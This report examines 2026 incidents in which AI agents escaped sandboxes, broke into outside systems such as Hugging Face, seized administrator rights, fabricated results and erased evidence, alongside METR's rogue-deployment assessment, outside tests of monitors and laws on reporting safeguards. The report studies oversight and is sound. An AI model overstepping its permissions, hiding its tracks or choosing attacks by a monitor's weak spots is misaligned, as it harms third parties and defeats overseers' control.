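| Anthropic: evaluations reach real systems, from April | A review of old transcripts | About 3 months | Evaluations paused after the review |
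| OpenAI: agent in training gets online, 20 September | A monitor | 15 minutes | About 2.5 hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert |

OpenAI's time to detection fell from 11 days in July to 15 minutes in September, roughly a thousandfold. Most of this drop probably came from wider monitoring coverage, since the monitors did not run on the July evaluations. The table doesn't show how much the monitors themselves improved.

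A list of known incidents also makes detection look faster for recent incidents than it really is. Suppose half of all incidents are detected within an hour and the other half after three months. A list of September's incidents made at the end of that month would include only the fast half, so detection would appear to take an hour at most. By January, the list would include both halves, and the average detection time would be about six weeks. Any list made in June would have missed Anthropic's April incidents.

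Kahn reports that Transluce AI, an independent research firm, found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. OpenAI had not commented. If Transluce is right, OpenAI's account of that weekend left out a more serious event than the one its monitor caught.

The times also don't give a detection rate. One catch in one attempt puts the 95% lower confidence limit at only 5%. Even that limit holds only if the attempt would have been recorded had the monitor missed it, and it might well not have been.

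Companies also sort similar behaviour into different categories. SiliconANGLE reports that OpenAI treated the Hugging Face attack as a conventional security incident and disclosed its role within a day, but regarded agents' activity on a wiki as another instance of misalignment it had already documented. OpenAI said that neither it nor the industry has a standard for reporting misalignment during training, evaluation and deployment. According to The Decoder, METR, which had documented dozens of earlier incidents, wants companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth.

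All the incidents in the table were also the kind that leaves traces, because an agent has to use a network to reach an outside system. An agent that quietly weakened safety research would leave no such trace, so the absence of this kind of sabotage from the table is not evidence that it would be caught in 15 minutes, or at all.

### Immature safeguards or unusual tests

Critics can point to the same failures recurring after repairs. OpenAI fixed the shared service on 5 and 6 July and resumed its evaluations on 7 July, but agents reached the internet again the next day. It strengthened its sandboxes in August, and another agent escaped in September. Chance also played a large part in how OpenAI and Anthropic discovered their worst failures. OpenAI learned of its agents' role in the attack because some of them had set off an alert while breaking into OpenAI's own systems, and Anthropic started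 looking because of OpenAI's public disclosure.

OpenAI replies that the July attack came from a rare combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and agents that influenced one another. The evidence partly supports this. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Some agents could also reason for far longer than OpenAI's products allow, and those that reasoned longer were more likely to join the board.

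The production safeguards were also missing. When OpenAI repeated ExploitGym with the instructions and software that surround its models in normal use, their tendency to attack outside infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. In preliminary experiments, the automatic reviewer OpenAI offers Codex users would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested.

A hundredfold reduction in how often the model attempts harm is large, but it depends on the model following its instructions, which a control argument cannot rely on. Even the lower rate can also produce many attacks over enough runs. If agents attacked outside systems in 1% of test runs and 0.01% of equally provocative runs in normal use, a million such runs in normal use would still produce 100 attacks. Ordinary tasks give an agent much less reason to attack anything, so the real number should be lower, though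 OpenAI's experiment did not measure by how much.

The reply also explains less about the safeguards than it seems to. To measure how well a model can hack, a developer has to switch off the classifiers that block hacking, but not a monitor that only reads what the agent does, because reading doesn't change the score. OpenAI could have monitored ExploitGym in July and has since required such monitoring. The sandbox was on, and the company had relied on it to make omitting the other safeguards acceptable.

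Some of the incidents also began with tasks that did not involve hacking. In OpenAI's training runs in May, one agent began to misuse the shared service while filling in a spreadsheet, and another did so when it needed a missing file of protein data. Another agent was told to set a particular date on a post on a practice social-media site, and it obtained full administrator rights on its machine to do so. The task in the September incident was to identify a blogger. These tasks were broken or impossible, but customers also give agents tasks with missing files and wrong permissions, usually by accident.

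The reply is strongest for agents that customers run, because the incidents in the table all come from training and evaluation. Some evidence from ordinary internal use is more favourable to the safeguards. OpenAI's long-running model kept working around its restrictions, but the company said, in a passage that thezvi quotes, that limited, monitored deployment revealed the problem in time to pause access. By then, however, the model had already posted outside its sandbox, and Meta's data exposure in March also came from an internal agent.

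## Independent checks on developers' safeguards

Most of the incidents of 2026 became known because an alert fired, a victim noticed something, or a company went back through its own records. Outside assessors can look for weaknesses before anyone comes to harm, if the company lets them in. METR has done much of this work so far. Beth Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, formed the group in 2022, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*

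### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, covers 16 February to 16 March. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models at the time, including their raw written reasoning. Each also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was. METR then wrote a private report for each company, as well as the public report. The companies decided which of their non-public information METR could disclose.

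Most outside assessments examine one model shortly before its release. METR instead assessed how each company used AI internally, an approach it had announced in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025). This approach suits internal agents better, because a company may use a model for months before releasing it, or never release it. One monitor may also cover several models, so a weakness in it can affect the oversight of all of them.

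METR's main question was whether internal agents could start a rogue deployment, in which agents run on their own without human knowledge or permission. METR sorted its evidence into means (what harmful actions agents could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether an attempt could succeed despite the safeguards).

To assess whether agents had the means for a rogue deployment, METR drew on information from the companies, six benchmarks, and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), where progress was easy to check, as in rebuilding an existing program, agents finished software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They did much worse at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent, skills on which a rogue deployment depends heavily. An agent can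 test a rebuilt program by running it and comparing the output, but it has no similar way to test whether its developer has noticed it hiding.

To assess agents' motives, METR collected 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, agents escaped from sandboxes, gave themselves extra privileges, made up results and tried to cover their tracks. The incidents came from system cards and other public documents, private reports from companies, and METR's own tests. METR rated each incident by how far the agent knowingly went beyond its limits and how much it did to avoid detection. Futurism's *Top AI Models Showing Disturbing Behavior as They Become More Advanced* (2026) describes an internal OpenAI agent that ignored an instruction to use particular software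 and then added code to erase the evidence.

METR concluded that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the task or appear to have finished it. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agent that had taken an egregious action to gain long-term power. It gave little weight to benchmarks of how often models misbehave in staged scenarios, which seems right because models often recognise such tests. The 44 incidents can't be used to estimate a rate of misbehaviour either, because nobody counted the sessions they came from and any incidents that went unnoticed are missing.

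On opportunity, METR found that the most advanced models needed to write out their reasoning to solve hard tasks, so monitors that read this reasoning would probably work. The finding rests partly on the models' design, because a network does a limited amount of computation for each fragment of text it produces and can follow a long chain of steps only by writing some of them down. METR also measured how well models did on four benchmarks without written reasoning. The companies stated that they had not intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible, though Anthropic had trained on it by accident in some runs. The monitors in use had caught many cases of harmful behaviour but varied in quality.

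METR concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but did not have the means to make it highly robust. They could not have hidden a deployment of significant scale from an active investigation by the company, or kept one running against a high-priority effort to shut it down.

The reassuring half of this conclusion depends far more on what the agents could not do than on how well the safeguards worked, which makes it largely an "inability argument" in safety-case terms. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months. The conclusion also assumes that the company is already investigating, and a small rogue deployment could continue for as long as nobody has a reason to. In July, OpenAI took nine days to recognise that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face.

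### What the companies could hold back

The four companies had no right to approve the public report, which METR considers a meaningful improvement on some earlier arrangements. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments. But METR states that the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability, and it lists the reasons.

Any company could have left without public notice at any point before it approved the use of its non-public information. Such an option can mislead the public even when every published result is accurate. Suppose ten companies join a similar study, four have poor safeguards, and two of those four leave after reading their private reports. Readers, unaware that anyone had left, would see poor results for two of eight companies, or 25%, when the true share was 40%.

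The companies could also redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves. METR noted a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, so some supporting details were removed without mention. METR says that, apart from the redactions it noted, nothing important to its conclusions is missing. Readers cannot check this, as with any audit of confidential material.

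METR's need to stay on good terms with the companies also affected the report. METR contested redactions only when it had fairly strong grounds, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. That may have been necessary to get four competitors to take part, but it makes the finding about monitors much less useful, because readers learn that quality varied but not which company had the weak monitor. The companies also have less reason to fear being last.

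METR stands by its conclusions despite these limits, and tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026. It does not appear to have published one by late November. METR's *Updates* list doesn't include a second report, but this is weak evidence because it omits the first one too. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) presented METR's newest capability results on 20 November, but these cover public models, not the companies' internal agents or safeguards. The paper's full title adds that such capabilities are getting harder to measure. This would be a problem for a second Frontier Risk Report, because the first relied on measured limits to what agents could do.

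### Outside tests of monitoring

The Frontier Risk Report relied mostly on what the companies said about their monitoring, but METR has also taken part in two direct tests. At Anthropic, a METR researcher spent three weeks testing part of its internal monitoring and security systems and found several previously unknown weaknesses. At OpenAI, researchers from METR and Redwood Research also found weaknesses. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI says it has fixed those affecting its production safeguards, but the testers had not verified the fixes when they published in October.

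Both exercises examined systems that the companies used on real agents, which is still rare. The exercises put the tested safeguards at level 4 of the evidence scale, and level 5 would require new tests of the repaired systems. Rechecking the known weaknesses would take much less work than finding them did, since the testers already have a list of them.

A search for weaknesses also doesn't measure how often a monitor catches sabotage. A monitor with no obvious gap may still miss a third of subtle sabotage, so a control argument based on these tests would need both the search results and a detection rate.

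### Evaluators inside the companies

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a developer with access close to an employee's. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged in an essay to bring such evaluators into the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised similar access. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Microsoft's Satya Nadella welcomed the idea but warned against letting a handful of entities control oversight. Later that month, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a voluntary White House accord pledging to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators.

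Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes access that would let evaluators watch models develop during training, follow the company's decisions about building and deploying them, and talk directly to employees. Evaluators could also check whether the company keeps its safety commitments and look for blind spots.

This access would probably help most with finding blind spots. An assessor with a finished report can check its claims but may not think to ask about a system it omits. Anthropic's February risk report, for example, left out the contractor platforms where the company's biological-weapons filter was not running. Someone with an employee's access could have asked for a list of every route to the models.

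On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to receive this kind of access. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that the team has six people, with company hardware, office space and access to internal tools broadly comparable to what Anthropic's own risk assessors have. Anthropic also encourages staff to share information with the team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. It compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators place permanent inspectors in the largest banks. The comparison makes the arrangement look stronger than it is, because Anthropic, unlike a bank, can remove the people inspecting it.

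METR has the highest of three levels of access. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, evaluators at the lowest level carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is at this level. Evaluators at the middle level see more and may publish without approval. In mid-October METR was the only evaluator at the highest level, so Accenture, the consultancy that Anthropic had named first, apparently did not yet have the employee-like access described in September.

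OpenAI had announced evaluators of its own by mid-November. thezvi, in *AI #195*, calls them "somewhat embedded".

### The dispute over commercial ties

Anthropic announced a partnership with Accenture on 18 September. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work, which includes red-teaming models, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of evaluation over five years. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* adds that Anthropic will also use other evaluators and that Accenture will also work for other AI developers.

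On the same day, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, asked in a public letter for evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". At a minimum, they said, frontier AI companies should not own or govern an evaluator, have other significant commercial business with it, or make any payment or reward depend on its findings.

Accenture seems to fail the second condition. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Accenture and Anthropic run a joint business group under a partnership from December 2025. Even if Anthropic pays for the evaluation whatever the result, a bad finding about Claude could reduce what Accenture earns from the joint group. Accenture could reduce this conflict of interest by separating its evaluators from the joint group, as accounting firms separate audit from consulting, but outsiders would then have to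 trust the separation.

There are still arguments for choosing Accenture. Anthropic argues that the firm knows how businesses use AI in practice, and a large consultancy can probably recruit faster than a non-profit. Barnes told Business Insider that METR had struggled to hire enough researchers, although it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months. Organisations like METR may be too small to supply embedded evaluators to every frontier developer.

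Critics, including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, also doubt that METR is independent, because it has links to people who work for Anthropic or have invested in it. According to METR, none of its money comes from AI companies or from executives at those companies. Its *Featured Research* acknowledges that companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, have provided access and tokens, the units in which they sell use of their models. Apollo Research excludes anyone with a financial interest in a company from evaluations of that company. Such rules deal with personal gain but don't address the reliance on goodwill that METR described in its Frontier Risk Report. An evaluator that takes no money can still lose its main source of evidence if a company withdraws access.

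### Who pays, who asks and who publishes

The arrangements of 2026 differ a good deal in how much they leave to the company.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Choice of questions | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's Frontier Risk Report, February to March | METR takes no payment | METR, across four companies | No company approval; companies could redact their own information or leave silently |
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, July to August | METR takes no payment | Limited to OpenAI's monitoring | Broad summary only; OpenAI could redact |
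| METR's review of Anthropic's August chapter on misalignment, October | METR takes no payment | Limited to what Anthropic had written | Anthropic could veto |
| METR inside Anthropic, since October | METR's own funding | METR, on risks, incidents and safety practices | No company approval; limited redactions |
| Accenture at Anthropic, from September | Anthropic | Model tests, alignment and safeguards | No settled standard for reporting |

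Anthropic says it pays Accenture directly because the work is urgent, and that in the long term the funding should come from pooled or government sources. A pool would change very little unless an independent body chose the evaluators. If one did, each company would pay into the pool regardless of the findings, and none could punish an evaluator by hiring a milder one the next year.

Reviewers' right to publish has improved fastest. Jurkovic and colleagues, who reviewed Anthropic's chapter on misalignment under the older terms, report that the company had the power to veto their review but did not redact anything. METR and Redwood gave OpenAI a 61-page internal report and agreed to publish only a summary. They could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted from the summary, and said they expected more transparency in future. Under the October arrangement, Anthropic cannot block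 METR's publications, but it may ask METR to remove information in narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture details. METR may then say what kind of information was removed and whether it agrees with the removal.

The first results show that under such terms, readers can learn roughly where an argument relies on missing evidence, but can't check that evidence. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on extensive access to non-public data. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from it, a wider right than the narrow categories of the October announcement. METR could say whether Anthropic had used this right and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the missing material. They did, at least in the accompanying study of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research.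 *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes METR's statement that Anthropic's redactions included some of the findings that most informed METR's conclusions about risk.

The choice of questions may matter most for AI control, though it gets less attention than money or redactions. METR's deepest access so far has produced a study of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, which is important but reveals little about whether Anthropic's monitors work. METR's summary of its tests on Claude Opus 5.5 likewise covers the model's ability to speed up AI research and explicitly excludes its alignment. Tom's Guide reports that companies keep considerable control over what outsiders see and which risks they investigate. Chance also plays a part. The test of Anthropic's monitoring came from a collaboration that an Anthropic employee started separately from METR's risk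 assessment.

An evaluator's access also limits which questions it can answer. METR wants outside investigators studying why an agent misbehaved to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff, and search the training data for similar behaviour. For the most thorough investigations, it also wants experiments that retrain a model with parts of the data removed. A company could let investigators publish freely and still prevent an unwelcome finding by withholding any one of these.

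### Too few people and too many secrets

METR's six researchers can read only a small fraction of what a frontier developer produces. If each of them read 50 transcripts a week and did nothing else, they would get through about 15,600 a year, or around 0.003% of the roughly 481 million that Anthropic searched in its July review. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues, in a comment in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, that six people "cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and that the parts they don't reach will go unexamined. He wants Anthropic to add evaluators as its models become more capable.

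The objection is fair, but it applies more to reading every record than to checking them. Embedded evaluators can use samples and software, as bank auditors do instead of re-adding every account. They can also use AI models to read transcripts, although the investigators of the Hugging Face attack found that their AI readers accepted the agents' claims too easily.

Adding evaluators also creates security risks. AI companies worry that evaluators who work inside several of them could carry proprietary information from one to another. During the OpenAI pilot, staff accompanied the two researchers on site, and the researchers' OpenAI-issued devices never left the premises. Evaluators are also targets for attackers. In 2026, attackers stole a METR key for using public models and, in a later incident, systematically probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information.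 These risks are manageable with six people inside one company, but they would grow if several firms each sent larger teams to every developer.

### Grades and claims

Public ratings are a cheaper kind of outside check. The best known is the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit. A panel of experts gives AI companies letter grades for their safety practices, based on public documents and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. The panel can compare what companies disclose and promise, including whether they let outsiders test their models, and a poor grade may embarrass a company into publishing more. But the panel does not test safeguards, so a company with a detailed policy and a weak monitor could get a better grade than one that has a good monitor but has published nothing about it.

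Apollo Research's *All Science Papers* proposes "training-run assessments", in which a third party examines versions of the model saved during training, the training tasks and rewards, and how the developer responded to warning signs. Apollo argues that testing the finished model will not be enough to assess the risk that it is scheming, or covertly pursuing aims of its own. It recommends that developers bring in third parties either to carry out these assessments or to verify the developers' own safety claims. Apollo has an interest in the idea because it intends to offer such assessments itself.

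Verifying claims one at a time would suit a small team, because each claim specifies what to count. One good candidate is OpenAI's figure from early 2026 that less than 0.1% of its internal coding agents' traffic was outside monitoring. An evaluator could draw 3,000 random sessions from the server logs and check whether the monitor had received each one. If none were missing, the rule of three would put the unmonitored share below 0.1% with 95% confidence. But if the true share were 0.05%, the sample would contain at least one unmonitored session 78% of the time, so the test would usually fail to confirm a true claim. A script can compare the server logs with the monitor's records, so the evaluator could check a million sessions instead. At the same 0.05% share, about 500 would be missing, clearly fewer than the 1,000 the claim allows.

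Other claims would need to be more specific before an evaluator could check them. For example, OpenAI says "considerably more" in its claim about the monitor for its long-running model, which no evaluator can confirm or refute without a number and a set of test cases. Asking for both would also stop a developer from choosing the most favourable interpretation after the evaluator had finished.

The most important claims are harder to check this way. Anthropic's August argument depends on its models being unlikely to have hidden harmful aims, which evaluators cannot count in a log. A training-run assessment could show whether the developer had rewarded deception or ignored warning signs, which would change how likely such aims are. To measure how the safeguards would perform if the aims existed, an embedded evaluator would need permission to red-team the live monitors, repeat the test after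 repairs, and publish both failures and successes.

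## What the law requires developers to show

Embedded evaluators work inside AI companies by invitation, which a company can withdraw if it dislikes their findings. A legal duty is harder to escape, but a law can make a developer describe its safeguards without requiring it to measure them, or require an outside check without making the result public.

### California's rules on internal use

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) covers developers of "frontier models", general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. A risk is catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The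 incident must also be of a type listed in the law, such as a model evading the control of its developer or user.

The framework must describe how the developer manages risks from its internal use of models, "including risks resulting from a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms". This is close to a legal description of AI control. The framework must also describe how the developer uses third parties to assess whether its safeguards work. But SB 53 sets no minimum coverage or detection rate, and it doesn't require developers to measure either.

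Under SB 53, a large developer that releases a model must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. Internal use doesn't count as a release, so the law required no such report on OpenAI's long-running model while only staff were using it. For internal use, the developer instead sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any risk assessment, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. The law doesn't specify what a summary must contain, and it exempts these summaries from public records requests.

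An earlier version of the bill would have made the assessments of internal models public. According to a California Legislature analysis, amendments replaced this requirement with the confidential summaries. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, but loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The attack on Hugging Face is not known to have injured anyone. It might still have qualified under another category, which covers models that deceive their developer to subvert controls or monitoring. That category excludes evaluations designed to elicit such behaviour and requires a materially increased catastrophic risk. Lawyers could argue about each of these conditions. From 2027 the state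 will produce a yearly anonymised report on the incidents it has reviewed, so the report won't reveal whose safeguards failed.

SB 53 also protects employees who are responsible for managing the risk of such incidents. If one of them reasonably believed that a weak monitor posed a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, they could report it to the state's attorney general, and the company could not lawfully retaliate. These reports are also exempt from public records requests.

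### The European code

The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, and to report serious incidents. This testing concerns the model, so a provider could do it thoroughly without red-teaming the monitor that watches its own agents.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with the Act. Under one measure in the Code's safety chapter, quoted by METR, signatories define "measurable" tiers for each serious risk, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. They define the tiers by what the model can do, and may add estimates of risk or of how the model tends to behave. A company can therefore meet this measure with numbers about its model, without giving any about its safeguards. Signatories send their full reports to the EU's AI Office,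 while the public generally gets summaries.

### How OpenAI puts the duties into practice

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is both the company's framework under SB 53 and its public summary under the European code. When it published the document on 28 May, OpenAI (2026) said that its older Preparedness Framework remained the basis of its safety work, including practices that go beyond the law.

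The document covers models that OpenAI has released. It covers internal models only "in some cases", for the risk that they circumvent oversight. It doesn't specify those cases, so a reader can't tell whether a particular internal agent falls under these procedures.

The framework defines three tiers for loss of control. A model at the first tier can deceive people in narrow scenarios when testers prompt it heavily. At the second tier, it can reliably evade detection across various evaluation methods, including monitoring of its written reasoning. At the third tier, monitoring can no longer reliably determine whether the model is evading human control. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except where they concern AI that improves itself.

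The tiers are relevant to AI control because they concern a model's ability to evade its monitors. But the public document doesn't define "reliably". A model that evades a monitor in 60% of attempts and one that does so in 95% could both fit the second tier, although the first would be caught eight times as often. OpenAI may give the EU a more precise definition.

OpenAI also promises not to release a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable levels", but it does not quantify those levels. It documents why it considers the risk acceptable and what might invalidate that judgement, as a safety case would. The framework does not commit OpenAI to publishing this document in full. OpenAI "may" seek outside experts' views on whether its safeguards are sufficient, but it does not have to.

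The framework says that OpenAI runs its models in sandboxes "with restricted egress by default", meaning limits on outgoing connections. OpenAI published this about two days after agents in training first got onto the internet, according to its own later account. The statement may still have been accurate, because a restriction can be the default and fail, but only a test of the restriction, rather than a description, could have shown readers whether it worked.

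### Audits and voluntary promises

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar to California's law but gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident instead of 15 days. Of the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois, only Illinois's SB 315 requires third-party audits, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). SB 315 requires these audits every year from 2028.

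The value of an audit depends on what the auditor must check. If a developer's framework says staff will review the monitor's alerts every week, an auditor can confirm from the records that they did, but only a test of the monitor would show how much it misses. The results of an annual test could also be out of date within months, once the developer has replaced its models.

California adopted a registry of AI auditors in 2026. The registry can make qualified auditors easier to find, but SB 53 does not require developers to hire an auditor.

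The White House accord of September 2026 adds no legal duty and no penalty for a company that breaks its promise to work with outside evaluators. A signatory could make that promise enforceable in California by including it in its SB 53 framework, because the state can fine large developers that don't follow their own frameworks.

### The proposed federal law

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House in July, would go further than any of these state laws in checking whether safeguards are sufficient. It would require every large developer to have an annual audit of whether it follows its framework. The auditor and the developer could have no financial interest in each other, and payment could not depend on the result.

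The largest developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization". This body would assess whether their monitoring and other safeguards are adequate, including for internal use, and report at least every six months to a new Under Secretary of Commerce. Under the bill, safeguards are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This standard would allow more risk for a more useful model, unlike the limit that the boiler's operators set.

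| Subject | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act, July text |
|---|---|---|
| Outside check | Developer describes its approach | Annual compliance audit; for the largest developers, also an assessment of adequacy at least every six months |
| Catastrophic risk from internal use | Confidential summaries to the state | Confidential summaries to the Under Secretary; also part of the six-monthly assessments |
| Loss of control | Reportable if it causes death or bodily injury | Reportable in every case |
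| Usual deadline for incidents | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe one occurred |
| Maximum penalty for breaking these rules | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation per day |

The July text's list of topics for a framework omits California's item on models circumventing oversight. The bill would also have barred states from imposing new substantive duties on developers for audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says that this clause was aimed at laws like those of California, New York and Illinois. The bill could therefore have displaced California's explicit duty on circumvention of oversight without replacing it. ARI, an advocacy group, objected that the ban on state rules would apply at once, while the market for federal verification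 would take years to develop.

Trahan is now rewriting the bill. On 19 November she released an outline that would preserve state laws that protect people more than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). As of 29 November, she had not released the full text. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) adds that the new version would expand incident reporting and require audits of AI systems that help build new models. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him. Democrats will control both chambers from January, which may improve the bill's chances in the House. But unfinished bills do not carry over to a new Congress, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce this one unless the current Congress passes it in its last weeks.

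### What a compliant developer could keep to itself

Suppose a large developer's monitor reads 60% of its internal agents' sessions and flags 70% of the harmful ones it reads, and a red team evaded it in 30 of 100 attempts. Under SB 53, the developer could publish a framework in which it says it monitors internal agents and regularly tests its safeguards, and send the state a summary rating the risk as low. If it reasonably believed that rating and did what the framework described, it could comply without publishing any of these numbers.

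Under the law, a large developer faces a fine if it makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about how it follows its framework. Claiming that the monitor catches nearly all harmful actions would therefore be legally risky, but saying that the company uses monitoring as one of several safeguards would probably be safe.

Enforcement may even discourage developers from committing to numbers. A developer that promised a 95% detection rate in its framework would violate the framework if a test showed 90%, but the same result would probably not violate a promise of "appropriate monitoring". Lawyers would therefore have good reason to prefer the vaguer wording, although the maximum fine of $1 million is small for such a company. It equals about two days of the reported cost of the review that OpenAI began after its agents' break-ins.

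The FRONTIER Act would give the government more information, but the public might still see little of it. Like SB 53, the Act would let developers redact trade secrets and security details from their publications. It would also let them redact their "risk-prevention mechanisms", and a developer might argue that a monitor's detection rate is one of these. The developer would have to describe and justify the redaction publicly and give the Under Secretary the full version.

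### Should the law require figures?

In the findings that open SB 53, the California Legislature states that voluntary reporting by developers is not consistent or sufficient, and that the public and the government need "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". These findings make part of the case for mandatory figures, but the law lets developers decide how much of their reporting consists of numbers.

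Without a legal requirement, companies have a reason to wait for others to publish their monitors' detection rates first. A developer that publishes a rate of 80% risks bad press, while a competitor with a rate of 50% can publish nothing and look no worse. If both had to publish, the developer with the better monitor would have an advantage. The law would have to require coverage, false-alarm rates and response times as well as detection rates for each kind of harm, because otherwise a company could report 100% detection from a monitor that flags everything.

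One objection is that such figures could help attackers. An attacker who saw that a monitor catches 99% of attempts to delete files but only 50% of subtle flaws in code would know which to try, and a misaligned agent could use the figures in the same way. California's lawmakers accepted a version of this argument when they made internal-use assessments confidential, on the grounds that disclosure could threaten public safety.

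The danger in publishing these figures comes mainly from breaking them down by kind of harm. An overall detection rate gives an attacker little help in choosing a method, and coverage figures don't have to identify the unmonitored systems. A law could therefore require developers to publish the totals and give the details to a regulator or auditor. Developers would then publish the details once they had fixed the weakness and outsiders had tested the fix. Anthropic has already published miss rates for Claude Code's auto mode, so developers can publish at least some figures of this kind while running a commercial product.

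But totals are easier to manipulate than detailed figures, which leads to a second objection, that the law could lock in poor measures. The monitor that catches 99% of deletions and 50% of subtle flaws has an overall detection rate of about 89% if subtle flaws make up 20% of the test cases. If the developer cuts that share to 5%, the rate rises to nearly 97% with no change to the monitor. The developer could therefore meet a legal target of 95% by making the test easier. Developers might also focus on whatever the law requires them to measure and neglect sabotage of research, which is much harder to score.

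A duty to report would do less damage than a legal target, because a company with a low figure could publish it without breaking the law. The duty could also require an independent tester to choose the cases, which would stop a developer from adding easy ones to raise its figure. Under the more flexible FRONTIER Act, each verification organisation would propose its own metrics when it applies for a licence, and the Under Secretary could revoke the licence if new technology made the organisation's methods obsolete. This would let measures improve without a new statute, but two developers with different verifiers might then report detection rates that can't be compared. The Under Secretary could prevent this by using the bill's power to set minimum assessment requirements, for instance by making every verifier run one shared set of test cases alongside its own.
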